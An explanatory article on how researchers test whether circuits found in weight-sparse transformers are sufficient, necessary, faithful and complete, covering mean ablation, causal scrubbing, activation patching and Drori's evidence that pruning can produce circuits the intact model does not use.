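The model can't find the type by looking back at the first `current`, because that token comes before `set()` and attention only moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The type is available at the `set()` token, but that token's embedding contains nothing about which variable it belongs to.

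Gao and colleagues believe that the model solves this in two hops:

1. A head in layer 4 that attends to recent tokens copies the embedding of `current` to the `set()` token. That token now carries both the name and the type.
2. When `current` appears again, a head in layer 6 uses the name as its query. The `set()` token has a matching key, because it now carries the name too. The head copies the type from there to the last token, and the model chooses `.add`.

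Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described a similar arrangement in ordinary transformers in 2021. One head labels each token with the token before it, and a later head searches for those labels.

Gao and colleagues are more cautious about this circuit than about the other two. They call their diagram a rough schematic and say the circuit doesn't divide neatly into a few parts with clear meanings. The circuit uses four query-key channels and three value channels across the two heads, and they don't say what each one means. OpenAI describes such explanations as partial but still useful for predicting what the model will do.

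A simpler strategy could also often succeed at this task. The two prompts in a pair differ only in the variable's initial value, so a model could look for any `set()` or `""` in the code without checking the variable's name. The evidence for name matching comes from the channels that the heads use. A prompt with two variables of different types would test name matching more directly, because the model would have to pick the right variable.

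### Connections outside the diagrams

Gao and colleagues hope that researchers will eventually find circuits without starting from a task. They could begin with a node whose meaning they know, follow its edges to other nodes and work out the mechanism from there. This would be easier if each node had few edges, so Gao and colleagues counted all the edges connecting the main parts of each circuit to the rest of the model.

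The main parts of the string circuit are two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel. They have 41 edges in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could understand this circuit without data from the task.

The bracket circuit is harder to trace. A simplified diagram shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but 283 edges connect the circuit's six channels to the rest of the network. The description also leaves out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which add another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues simplified the circuit by hand, removing apparently redundant parts and rescaling others to compensate. They think the circuit would probably be difficult to trace without task data.

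The variable circuit has seven channels and 100 edges, and Gao and colleagues say that it may also be difficult to understand without task data. It has about 14 edges per channel, compared with about 10 per part in the string circuit and 47 per channel in the bracket circuit. Since it is not much more densely connected than the string circuit, the difficulty may have more to do with what its channels represent. The researchers could not give each one a simple meaning.

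An edge that a circuit doesn't use may still affect the task. The string circuit's 32 unused edges all have nonzero weights, so other parts of the intact model can influence the circuit's neurons and channels, or receive signals from them, through those edges. The edge counts also include only edges connected to components that the researchers had already found. If the model had a second way to close strings that shared no neurons or attention channels with the first, the count of 41 would not include its edges.

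## What must a circuit show to count as complete, and which tests did the first circuits pass?

A nonzero weight outside a circuit may or may not matter for the task. To find out, researchers ablate parts of the model and measure how its performance changes. They judge circuits by four criteria:

- **Sufficient:** the circuit performs the task when researchers ablate everything outside it.
- **Necessary:** the rest of the model fails the task when researchers ablate the circuit.
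- **Faithful:** the circuit does the task in the way the intact model does it.
- **Complete:** the circuit leaves out nothing that contributes to the behaviour in the intact model.

An ablation experiment can directly show that a circuit is sufficient or necessary. Researchers have to infer whether it is faithful or complete, because those are claims about how the intact model works. A circuit can be sufficient but not faithful if ablation lets the model reach the answer in a way the intact model never does. A circuit can also describe one mechanism correctly but be incomplete because the model has another.

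Researchers don't agree on how to use the last two words. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call a circuit faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model, which is a form of sufficiency. Arora and colleagues use a similar definition, but their "completeness" measures necessity. If m is the average preference for the right answer, they calculate

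faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

completeness = (m(rest) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)),

where "rest" is the model without the circuit and "nothing" is the model with every node ablated. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* that this second meaning is a redefinition. They use it too, because Wang and colleagues' original test requires a very large number of ablations and can be unreliable when researchers run only a few. A good completeness score in a recent paper may therefore mean only that the model needs the circuit.

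### The subset test

Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a dense model with 144 attention heads, predicts who receives something in a sentence. If the sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John give a drink to someone, the next word should be "Mary". They measured performance as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". The whole model averaged 3.56, and a circuit of 26 heads averaged 0.46 less, or 87% of the whole model's score.

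Three of these heads copy the right name to the output. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which don't normally copy the name, had taken over. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit and concluded that matching the model's performance is not enough to show that a circuit is complete.

They proposed a stricter criterion. Let C be the circuit, M the model and F the performance. For every subset K of the circuit, the incompleteness score

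|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. In other words, the circuit and the model should perform alike, and should continue to do so as researchers remove the same nodes from both.

Suppose a model has two identical paths to the answer and needs only one. A circuit containing one path performs as well as the model. If we remove that path from both, the circuit fails while the model still succeeds using the other path, so the score is large.

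The common tests for sufficiency and necessity are special cases of this one. The sufficiency test compares the circuit with the intact model, which is the case where K is empty. The necessity test compares an empty circuit with the rest of the model, which is the case where K is the whole circuit. The other subsets test the circuit with only part of it missing.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Random subsets and whole groups of heads with the same function all gave small scores. They then built subsets one node at a time, always adding the node that increased the score most, and found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The circuit therefore failed the hardest version of the test, and most of the subsets responsible had no obvious meaning.

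The researchers also tested a simpler circuit that left out the backup heads and some heads that push against the right answer. Its performance was within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's differed by 0.46, so anyone choosing by performance alone would have picked the simpler circuit. But tests on random subsets and whole groups of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete.

The subset test is more practical for very small circuits. The 12-node circuit for closing strings has only 4,096 subsets, so researchers could test all of them. Gao and colleagues do not report doing so.

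### A circuit that passes both common tests

Suppose three nodes affect a model's choice between two answers. The margin is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. Nodes A and B each add 3 to the margin, and node C subtracts 2. Ablating a node sets its contribution to zero. The task loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)), so a margin of zero gives a loss of 0.693, the same as assigning each answer a 50% probability.

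The intact model has a margin of 4. Now suppose that pruning returns a circuit containing only node A:

| Nodes removed | Circuit of A alone | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| None | margin 3, loss 0.049 | margin 4, loss 0.018 |
| A | margin 0, loss 0.693 | margin 1, loss 0.313 |

Circuit A has a loss of 0.049, well below the usual target of 0.15, so it is sufficient. Removing it from the model raises the loss about 17-fold, from 0.018 to 0.313, so it also appears to be necessary. Yet the circuit omits two nodes that are active every time the model does the task.

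The subset test shows this when K contains A. Without A, the circuit performs at chance, with a loss of 0.693, while the model has a loss of 0.313 and still gives the right answer a probability of 0.73. Something outside the circuit must be supporting the right answer.

Because this circuit has only one node, the subset test amounts to removing that node and checking that the rest of the model does no better than chance. Arora and colleagues' completeness score would also reveal the problem, since it would be 0.25 instead of 0, but a report that removal "severely" harms the model would not.

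The example also shows why pruning might select such a circuit. Either A or B alone meets the target, so different runs could return different circuits. Chen and colleagues describe such variation between runs as a symptom of incompleteness. Pruning would never include node C, because it increases the loss. A circuit of A and B would have a loss of 0.002, so it would do the task better than the original model.

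Gao and colleagues rescale the circuit's logits after pruning, which can hide the omission further. Multiplying A's margin by 4/3 would give exactly the intact model's loss, even though B and C would still be missing.

Even the subset test would miss omitted nodes that cancel each other. If B added 2 instead of 3, it would cancel C exactly, and the circuit of A alone would match the model for every K.

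### What the sparse circuits passed

Gao and colleagues report that their circuits are both sufficient and necessary. Mean-ablating everything outside a circuit leaves the task loss at the target, while ablating only the circuit severely impairs performance.

The removal test is more informative than the sufficiency test. The pruning algorithm searches for circuits that remain accurate when everything else is ablated, so every circuit it returns is sufficient by construction. It doesn't search for circuits whose removal harms the model, so the removal test could easily have failed.

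Damage from removing nodes can be misleading, because ablating almost anything would harm a fragile model. The sufficiency result controls for this. Ablating all the nodes outside the circuit at once leaves the task loss at 0.15 nats, whereas ablating the few nodes in the circuit severely impairs the model, so the circuit clearly contains something specific to the task.

Gao and colleagues also removed circuits of different sizes. The model performed slightly worse without the larger, more accurate circuits than without the smaller ones. If the smaller circuits had missed a strong backup that the larger ones included, removing the larger ones should have done much more damage. This is mild evidence against such backups, though the same search produced all the circuits and could have missed the same nodes each time.

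Chen and colleagues' analysis helps explain which missing inputs a circuit can rule out by passing both tests. They describe circuits as combinations of three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour includes every input to the AND and ADDER gates but only one to each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour includes every input to the OR and ADDER gates but only one to each AND gate.

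A circuit that passed both tests perfectly would therefore contain every input to all three kinds of gate, which is a good reason to run the two tests together. For example, if a circuit left out a backup that could do the task alone, the model would still work without the circuit.

However, the argument holds only if the scores are perfect and every input to an ADDER gate contributes significantly to the sum. Gao and colleagues allow a loss of 0.15 in the sufficiency test, and they describe the damage in the removal test without setting a threshold. The circuit of node A in the example above is part of an ADDER gate, and it passes both tests because neither requires a perfect score. Chen and colleagues also find that learned masks of the type Gao and colleagues use recover OR gates only partially.

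The bracket-counting circuit contains some redundancy. Attention layer 2 writes the nesting depth to channel 1249, and attention layer 3 then writes a very similar signal to the same channel. One head in layer 3 repeats layer 2's calculation, and another copies layer 2's result. For simplicity, Gao and colleagues ablated layer 3 and scaled up layer 2's signal to compensate.

They first checked that the two signals were largely interchangeable. Removing layer 3's contribution to the channel raised the loss over the pretraining distribution by 0.004 nats per token. Replacing it with a linear function of layer 2's contribution raised the loss by only 0.0007, so the replacement preserved about 82% of the benefit of layer 3's contribution. The remaining 18% depends on something layer 2's signal does not capture, which may have nothing to do with closing lists.

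This simplification makes the diagram easier to read but omits an active part of the model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that rescaling can hide superposition when researchers use it more freely. They had evidence that the omitted part was redundant in this case, but they usually have none for nodes that the pruning algorithm drops.

### Averages over all of pretraining

The result of a mean ablation depends on the texts used to compute the average. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that averaging removes information that varies across those texts but keeps information they all share.

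Wang and colleagues used this property deliberately by averaging over sentences with the same grammar as those in their task but with three unrelated names. This removed information about which name appeared twice but preserved grammatical information, such as whether a word was a verb, so their circuit did not have to explain how the model handles grammar.

Gao and colleagues average over the entire pretraining distribution, so the circuit must perform more of the computation itself. In the string task, for example, every prompt contains an unclosed string. A node that is active inside strings might have the value 1 on every task prompt and an average of 0.2 over pretraining. Averaging over the task would leave the node at 1, so the circuit could rely on it without including it. Averaging over pretraining sets it to 0.2, which no longer indicates that a string is open.

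Leo Gao calls this a "slightly stronger notion of circuit faithfulness" in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The sparse circuits also have much smaller parts than Wang and colleagues' circuit, which includes 26 whole attention heads of 64 channels each and does not explain the MLP layers.

However, pretraining averages are often further from the values that nodes take on the task, so the remaining nodes receive less familiar inputs. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit has to perform depends partly on how researchers ablate the rest of the model.

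### What activation patching leaves out

A common alternative to mean ablation is to run the model on one prompt while giving the nodes outside the circuit their activations from a similar prompt with a different answer. This keeps the activations realistic, but it can test only for computation that differs between the two prompts. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts reveals components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognise a political leader or determine that the answer should be a country.

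Gao and colleagues found the same problem in the variable-type task with varying names. One prompt in a pair might begin with `items = set()` and the other with `items = ""`. The name changes from pair to pair but is the same within a pair. If a node copies the name to the end of the prompt, replacing its value with the one from the other prompt would therefore change nothing, and a circuit could omit the node without performing worse.

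Mean ablation replaces that node's value with an average over many names and contexts, which does not identify `items`. If the model needs the name, the circuit now has to include the node. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found that circuits scored well much more easily with activation patching, but the circuits were unsatisfying on inspection.

This supports their claim that mean ablation produces more complete circuits than activation patching on paired prompts. It does not show that the circuits are complete, because the comparison is with a method that supplies part of the answer. Researchers can also reduce this problem in activation patching by choosing prompts that differ in more ways. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend confirming a circuit on a wide range of prompts, so that every variable it is supposed to handle changes.

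### The two conditions of causal scrubbing

Gao and colleagues say that full confidence in their circuits would require some variant of causal scrubbing. This test starts from an explanation of what each part of a model represents, then replaces activations in every way that should leave the model's performance unchanged if the explanation is right.

*Causal scrubbing* allows two kinds of replacement, which Gao and colleagues state as two conditions for a circuit:

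1. If two values of a node have the same meaning, researchers should be able to swap them. For example, if a channel represents "double quote", its value on one double-quoted prompt should work equally well on another.
2. If a node is irrelevant, researchers should be able to give it any value that it takes in the pretraining data.

The test makes many such replacements at once, often one on top of another, so small errors in an explanation can add up. The original researchers tried it on a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance. They scored explanations on a scale where 100% is the normal model's loss and 0% is the loss after shuffling the correct answers. Partial explanations scored 84% and 88%, but a more specific one that combined all their claims scored 72%.

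They also tested an explanation of induction, in which a model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts what followed it. A simple version recovered only 35% of the performance, which led the researchers to computation that this version had omitted. When they let information flow along additional paths and let the heads compare three tokens at a time, the explanation recovered 86%.

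Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully meet either condition.

### Reducing each node to two values

Gao and colleagues tested their circuits against the first condition by checking whether each node could work as an on-off switch. If a node means only "this is a double quote", it should not matter whether its activation is 3.1 or 5.2, as long as it is clearly on.

Each node could take only two values, ℓ and r. Activations below the midpoint between ℓ and r became ℓ, and all others became r. With ℓ = 0 and r = 4, for example, an activation of 0.3 becomes 0, while 3.1 and 5.2 both become 4.

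To choose starting values, they tried cutting each node's range at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from its lowest to its highest activation. They used the average activation on each side of the cut as ℓ and r, and kept the cut that reduced performance least. They then trained the circuit while gradually changing each node from passing on its exact activation to acting as a step function. Finally, they measured the task loss with every node restricted to two values.

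Reducing nodes to two values often worked, but not on every task, and the results were noisy. When the number of nonzero weights stayed the same, circuits from models with more total weights, including zeros, tended to tolerate the change better. Allowing more nonzero weights in a model of fixed size also generally helped, though it made circuits larger. The sparsest models therefore have smaller circuits, but the nodes in them are harder to reduce to two values. This may be because each node in a smaller circuit must carry more information in the strength of its activation.

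Some nodes that seemed understandable could not be reduced to two values without losing information. The nesting-depth node needs three levels, and some attention keys increase steadily through the prompt so that the head attends more to recent tokens. Failing this test therefore does not mean that a node is uninterpretable.

Even if the experiment succeeds and a node works as a switch, researchers still have to describe correctly when it switches on, though they don't have to explain the exact strength of its activation. The experiment also took place inside pruned circuits, so it cannot detect computation that pruning had already removed. It mainly tests whether the descriptions of the included nodes are adequate, not whether the circuits are complete.

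### Giving irrelevant nodes realistic values

The second condition directly concerns completeness because it applies to the nodes that a circuit leaves out. Causal scrubbing lets these nodes vary over their full normal range of values, whereas mean ablation holds each one at a single value. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this condition alone much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

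A circuit can meet the 0.15 loss target under mean ablation but miss it under resampling. Suppose a circuit has a margin of 3, and the nodes outside it add either 2 or −2 to that margin with equal probability across the pretraining data. Their average contribution is zero, so mean ablation leaves the margin at 3 and the loss at 0.049. If we resample their values instead, the margin is 5 half the time and 1 the other half. The losses are then 0.007 and 0.313, which average 0.16.

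This failure has two possible explanations. The intact model may contain something that keeps these nodes from disturbing the answer, in which case the circuit is missing part of the mechanism. Or the nodes may be largely inactive on task prompts, and the test disturbs them in a way that never happens when the intact model does the task. A poor score under the second condition is therefore a reason to investigate further, but does not by itself prove that a circuit is incomplete.

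Causal scrubbing can also accept an incomplete explanation. *Causal scrubbing* gives the example of a model that follows a rule of thumb and has other parts that suppress the rule when it doesn't apply. An explanation that ignores those parts can overestimate how much the rule contributes, so the rule may appear to account for all of the model's performance even though other components also help.

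Few explanations do well on tests this strict. Leo Gao writes that every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strongest measures researchers can devise, so researchers have to use weaker ones to make progress. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop causal scrubbing, later wrote that poor results with the method helped convince the team to stop working on interpretability. But another researcher replied that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well. The sparse circuits' failure to meet the standard is therefore normal for the field, but what they omit is still unknown.

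### The defence of mean ablation

Gao and colleagues argue that using averages instead of the full range of values is "not so bad". They respond to three criticisms from the researchers who developed causal scrubbing.

Replacing a node's activation with its average may give the node a value it never normally takes. If a node is always either 0 or 10, for example, its average might be 5. Gao and colleagues argue that this matters only if the circuit depends on the ablated nodes, and that even then such values should harm performance much more often than they help.

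That is plausible for a set of nodes chosen at random, but pruning tries many sets and keeps those with a low loss, so it can find the rare combinations in which the ablation helps. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* reports pruned circuits that work differently from the intact model, though Drori found them with zero ablation. Some researchers now ablate random or adversarially chosen subsets of the nodes outside the circuit to reduce how much the search gains from such combinations.

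Ablating nodes can change a model's performance in ways unrelated to the nodes' normal role. For example, it might shift every answer in one direction and happen to correct an existing error. Gao and colleagues say this probably adds noise and makes circuits look worse on average, so it is unlikely to make the models seem more interpretable than they are.

But the circuit reported for each task is the best from 256 pruning attempts, and choosing the best of many noisy results favours those whose errors happen to raise the score. Ablation can also improve performance systematically by removing nodes that oppose the right answer. When Miller and colleagues retested Wang and colleagues' circuit, resampling gave consistently lower scores than mean ablation, and under some methods the median score was well over 100% of the model's logit difference. A score above 100% means that the circuit favours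 the right name more strongly than the whole model does.

The reply is more convincing for the comparison between sparse and dense models. Gao and colleagues searched equally hard for small circuits in both, so lucky results should have helped both. Lucky results would distort the comparison only if one kind of model offered more opportunities for them.

Mean ablation fixes activations at their averages, but the intact model may depend on how those activations vary. Gao and colleagues found that removing the circuit destroys performance, which they say makes this problem less likely but does not rule it out.

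Removal does make a strong, independent backup unlikely. But it tests whether the model depends on the nodes inside the circuit, while the criticism is about the nodes outside it, and the intact model may depend on both. Suppose a circuit has a loss of 0.01 on 95% of prompts, but on the other 5% it favours the wrong answer and has a loss of 2. In the intact model, nodes outside the circuit correct those mistakes. The circuit's average loss is about 0.11, which meets the 0.15 target. Removing the circuit also makes the model fail at the task, because the correcting nodes cannot do it alone. The circuit would pass both of Gao and colleagues' tests, even though it leaves out nodes that the intact model needs to get 5% of prompts right.

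## Can pruning return a circuit that the model does not use?

A pruned circuit may leave out something the intact model does, such as correcting mistakes on a few prompts. It may also do the task by a mechanism that the intact model doesn't use. In February 2026, Drori presented four pieces of evidence for this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The circuits came from weight-sparse models, were small, and looked easy to interpret.

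### How removing nodes can create an ability

Pruning can add new behavior without changing a model's weights, because the output is a sum of many contributions and removing some of them changes the total.

Suppose the right answer is "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one, and only two nodes affect the choice. Node P raises the right answer's logit by 5 relative to the wrong answer's, and node Q lowers it by 5.

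| Nodes kept | Margin | Probability of the right answer | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q (intact model) | 0 | 50% | 0.693 |
| P | 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 |
| Q | −5 | 0.7% | 5.007 |

The intact model can't do this task because P and Q cancel. Removing Q leaves a circuit that does it almost perfectly. The circuit would also seem necessary, since removing P from the model raises the loss from 0.693 to 5.007.

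Mean ablation doesn't prevent this. Q favours "is" after female names and "when" after male ones, so its effect changes sign with gender. If the positive and negative values average to zero, replacing Q with its mean is the same as setting it to zero.

The nodes can also cancel as groups rather than in pairs. If 500 nodes each add 0.1 to the margin and another 500 each subtract 0.1, the total is zero, but a circuit that keeps only 50 of the helpful nodes has a margin of 5. A trained model could easily contain such nodes, because each may be useful for other predictions and training only requires their sum to be right. In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher reported similar problems with circuits built from pieces of a model's weights. The researcher wrote that ablating many nodes in a large enough graph can produce "basically any end result you want".

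### A circuit for a meaningless task

Drori tested whether pruning could find a circuit for a nonsense task that the model has no reason to perform. Drori kept the sentences of the pronoun task but changed the correct answer from "he" to "is" and from "she" to "when". The correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was therefore "when".

Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a task loss below 0.05 nats, which means it typically gave the right word a probability of over 95%. The loss compared that word with the whole vocabulary, so the circuit had to choose between "is" and "when" and also make every other word, such as "he" or "she", unlikely.

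The ordinary task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Drori finds this somewhat reassuring, but is worried that such a small circuit can do the nonsense task at all. The difference in size would also be hard to use as a test, because researchers don't know in advance how many nodes a real ability needs. A 30-node circuit could be spurious, or it could describe a genuine ability that is more complicated than choosing a pronoun.

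The model probably does use part of the nonsense circuit. It needs to detect gender to choose pronouns, and the circuit can reuse that information. The link from gender to "is" and "when" is spurious. Someone who interpreted the whole circuit might therefore describe its early steps correctly but be wrong about how the model uses their output.

The search has a lot of freedom to find such links. The narrowest of Drori's sparse models has two layers and 1,024 channels, which gives it about 22,500 nodes if its layers have the same proportions as those in Gao and colleagues' models. There are about 10^98 ways to choose 30 of these nodes, so specifying one choice takes about 326 bits. Sorting ten names into two groups takes at most 10 bits. This doesn't guarantee that a circuit for the nonsense task exists, but it makes the result less surprising.

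### Attention that pruning removes

The nonsense task shows that pruning can produce an ability the model lacks. Drori also found that pruning can change how the model performs a task it can already do.

One circuit for the ordinary pronoun task has attention nodes in only one head. In the intact model, this head attends strongly from the last token to the name. In the circuit, pruning has removed all the head's query and key channels by setting them to zero. Every query-key product is then zero, so the softmax spreads attention equally over all tokens. Mean ablation would have a similar effect, since every token would have the same key.

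The circuit works anyway because the value channels it keeps respond strongly to names and very weakly to other words. In a prompt of seven tokens, the head passes on one seventh of the name's value and little else, which is enough to distinguish "he" from "she".

Drori concludes that the circuit misses a crucial part of what the intact model does. The two mechanisms should also behave differently as the prompt gets longer. If attention is uniform, the signal from the name should weaken, as in the dilution attack on the bracket circuit. A head that attends to the name could keep the signal strong.

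The bracket circuit of Gao and colleagues also depends on nearly uniform attention, but the dilution attack worked on the unpruned model, which suggests that the model uses this mechanism too. No such test supports the uniform attention in Drori's pronoun circuit, and the attention in that unpruned model is not uniform.

### Nodes that change their meaning

A node's weights stay the same during pruning, but its activation can change because most of its inputs are missing. Drori gives three examples:

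| Node | In the circuit | In the intact model |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1651 in layer 0, indirect-object task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output 244 in layer 1, indirect-object task | Positive if the first name is female, negative if it is male | Does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| MLP output 1455 in layer 1, question-mark task | Negative on questions, near zero elsewhere | Does not identify questions at the last token |

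The change in node 1651 may be the least serious. If the node is near zero for the gender it doesn't respond to, both before and after pruning, its activation is higher for male names than for female names in both cases. Later layers could then get the same information from it, even though a person would label it "female name" in one case and "male name" in the other.

This can't explain the other two changes. In the circuit, attention output 244 lowers the logit for "him" when the first name is female. In the intact model, its activation at the last token, where the model predicts the pronoun, doesn't depend on that name, so it can't have the same effect there.

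This kind of change could happen when a node's inputs cancel each other. Suppose one input adds 2 when the first name is female and subtracts 2 when it is male, and another input does the reverse. The node's value doesn't depend on gender in the intact model, but it does if pruning removes only one of these inputs.

In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models* (2026), Faumi found a related effect in GPT-2. Faumi removed 30% of the model's MLP neurons, chosen by weight magnitude, and left all 26 attention heads in Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit intact. The heads that normally copy the right name to the output then had the opposite effect, and the model chose the right name only 17.7% of the time. Faumi was studying compression, not testing Gao and colleagues' algorithm, but the result shows that a component can survive pruning without keeping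 its role.

Three examples are too few to show how often nodes change their meaning in weight-sparse circuits. For a broader measure, Drori also ranked nodes by how much ablating each one raised the task loss, then checked how many of the top 20 or so were in the circuit. All the circuits did poorly, but many of the missing nodes were active on a wide range of inputs and had no obvious meaning. Drori suspects that these nodes only keep other activations in their normal range, as a constant bias might, and isn't convinced that a faithful circuit has to include them.

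Looking at a node's activations in the intact model is a safer way to label it. Gao and colleagues did this for some important nodes, including the quote-type channel and the nesting-depth channel. Their description of the variable-type circuit relies more on inspecting the circuit, so it is more vulnerable to this problem.

### Circuits that fail on new prompts

Drori's last experiment used the indirect-object task and a sparse model 3,072 channels wide. Every prompt in the pruning data named two people of different genders, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". A circuit can get these prompts right with either of two rules:

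- **First-name rule:** choose the pronoun that matches the first person's gender.
- **Second-name rule:** choose the pronoun for the gender opposite to the second person's.

The rules disagree when both people have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first-name rule gives "him" and the second-name rule gives "her".

Counting only "him" and "her", the intact model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.89 when the two names differed in gender and 0.81 when they had the same gender. The second-name rule is wrong on every same-gender prompt, so the model must rely mainly on the first name.

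Drori ran the pruning algorithm 100 times with different random starting masks and data orders, and kept the 77 circuits with a loss below 0.15 nats. Many of these gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, which suggests that they contained only the second-name rule. Others behaved very differently, even though all the runs had the same hyperparameters. The random seed could therefore determine which rule a researcher finds.

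A rough calculation suggests that pruning strengthened the second-name rule nearly sixfold. It assumes that each rule contributes a fixed amount to the margin and that the average probabilities apply to every prompt. The intact model's probabilities of 0.89 when the genders differ and 0.81 when they are the same correspond to margins of 2.09 and 1.45. The first-name rule therefore contributes 1.77, and the second-name rule adds or subtracts a net 0.32. In a circuit containing only the second-name rule, that rule must contribute about 1.82 to reach a loss of 0.15.

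Adding a third node to the earlier example shows how ablation tests can miss the problem. Suppose node R follows the first-name rule and node P follows the second-name rule, while node Q always cancels P:

| Nodes kept | Margin, different genders | Margin, same gender |
|---|---|---|
| P, Q and R (intact model) | 5 | 5 |
| R | 5 | 5 |
| P | 5 | −5 |
| Q and R (P removed) | 0 | 10 |

When the genders differ, the circuit containing only P has the same margin as the intact model, and removing P leaves the model at chance. So the circuit passes the tests for sufficiency and necessity. It also passes Wang and colleagues' subset test, because P is its only node. These tests can't distinguish P from R on the pruning prompts, but a single same-gender prompt can.

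However, researchers have to think of such a prompt, which is harder when they don't know which other rules fit the data. The variable-type task is similarly ambiguous because a model could often do it without matching the variable's name. The circuit that Gao and colleagues found keeps its name-matching channels even though pruning favours smaller circuits, which is mild evidence that the model needs them.

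### Masks on random networks

If choosing which nodes to keep can create an ability, it should do so even in an untrained network. Drori cites earlier work on images in which this happened.

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019), Zhou, Lan and colleagues froze networks at their random initial weights and trained only a mask that kept or deleted each weight. Without a mask, such a network recognises handwritten digits about 10% of the time, no better than chance. With a learned mask, its accuracy rose to 95.3%, compared with 97.7% for a network trained normally. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories, a masked network reached 65.4% and a normally trained one 75.4%. The researchers concluded that masking is a form of training.

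Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended the result to ImageNet, a much harder image benchmark. They took a random network with 69 million weights and kept 30% of them. The remaining network had an accuracy of 73.3%, the same as a trained network with about as many weights.

They also explain why such subnetworks should exist. Let q be the probability that any given subnetwork performs well, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none performs well is roughly (1 − q)^S. If q is one in a trillion and S is 100 trillion, this is about e^(−100), which is effectively zero. Large networks have far more than 100 trillion subnetworks.

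The effect extends beyond images to translation. Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, built a translation model by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. On a German-English benchmark, it scored 29.45 BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. With pretrained word embeddings, it scored 34.14, which is 98% of a small trained transformer's score.

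These masks had much more freedom than the ones in Drori's experiments. Choosing 30% of 69 million weights can encode about 60 million bits, compared with a few hundred bits for choosing 30 nodes. Ramanujan and colleagues got their best results when they kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, and accuracy was worst when they kept almost none or almost all of them. Their work shows that a mask can create an ability, but not that a circuit of a few dozen nodes can, for which the nonsense task is better evidence.

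A mask's success can still depend heavily on what the network has learned. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used learned masks to look for linguistic abilities in BERT, a pretrained language model. They ran the same search on BERT with random layers but trained word embeddings, and on a fully random version:

| Task | Trained BERT | Random layers | Fully random |
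|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Grammatical relations | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Names of people, places and organisations | 87.94 | 68.09 | 30.83 |

The trained layers account for a large share of the score on grammatical relations. On parts of speech, random layers score nearly as well as trained ones, probably because a word's embedding often reveals its part of speech. The search also trained a small output layer for each task, so the scores on random models did not come from the mask alone.

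Cao and colleagues regard this as support for pruning. On trained BERT, the masks did better on all three tasks than a conventional probe, which trains a small network on the model's activations. On fully random BERT, they did worse than the probe on two of the three. Pruning was therefore generally less able than the method it was meant to replace to produce an ability the model had not learned.

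The comparison with a random model is a useful control for any claim that rests on a learned mask. If the same search succeeds on random weights, the result may show little about what the model learned in training. *Break It Down* (2023) included this control for that reason when it used masks to look for separate subnetworks inside trained models. Drori's nonsense task is a similar control, but it changes the task instead of the weights.

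### The lottery ticket objection

One commenter on Drori's post objected that the results on random networks were just an example of the lottery ticket hypothesis. The commenter compared masking to searching through randomly shaped pieces of metal until one happens to work as a screw. Finding one, the commenter argued, doesn't prove that you can learn nothing about a real screw's purpose from its shape.

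The reply was that the lottery ticket hypothesis concerns a different result. Frankle and Carbin's hypothesis is that a random network contains small subnetworks that can learn a task well when trained on their own. In the results Drori cites, the subnetwork performs well as soon as the mask is applied, without any training of the remaining weights. The commenter accepted the correction.

The correction doesn't fully answer the point about screws. A circuit from a trained model is more likely to have a purpose than one from a random network, and its structure can correctly explain how the circuit itself works. But we can't tell what the circuit's nodes do in the intact model just because the circuit works on its own, as we can't tell what a piece of scrap was originally for just because it works as a screw. For that, we need evidence about how the intact model uses those nodes.

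### Do the findings apply to OpenAI's circuits?

Drori ran all four tests on circuits made with zero ablation, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. Cancellation and uniform attention can occur with either method, but they may be less common in the larger circuits that Drori got from mean ablation. The four tests don't show how many of the failures would remain with mean ablation.

Drori's models were also shallower than OpenAI's and were trained on stories instead of code. Drori trained the sparse models alongside bridges, which are learned maps between the activations of a sparse model and a dense one. The tests did not use the bridges, and Drori expects sparse models trained without them to give much the same results.

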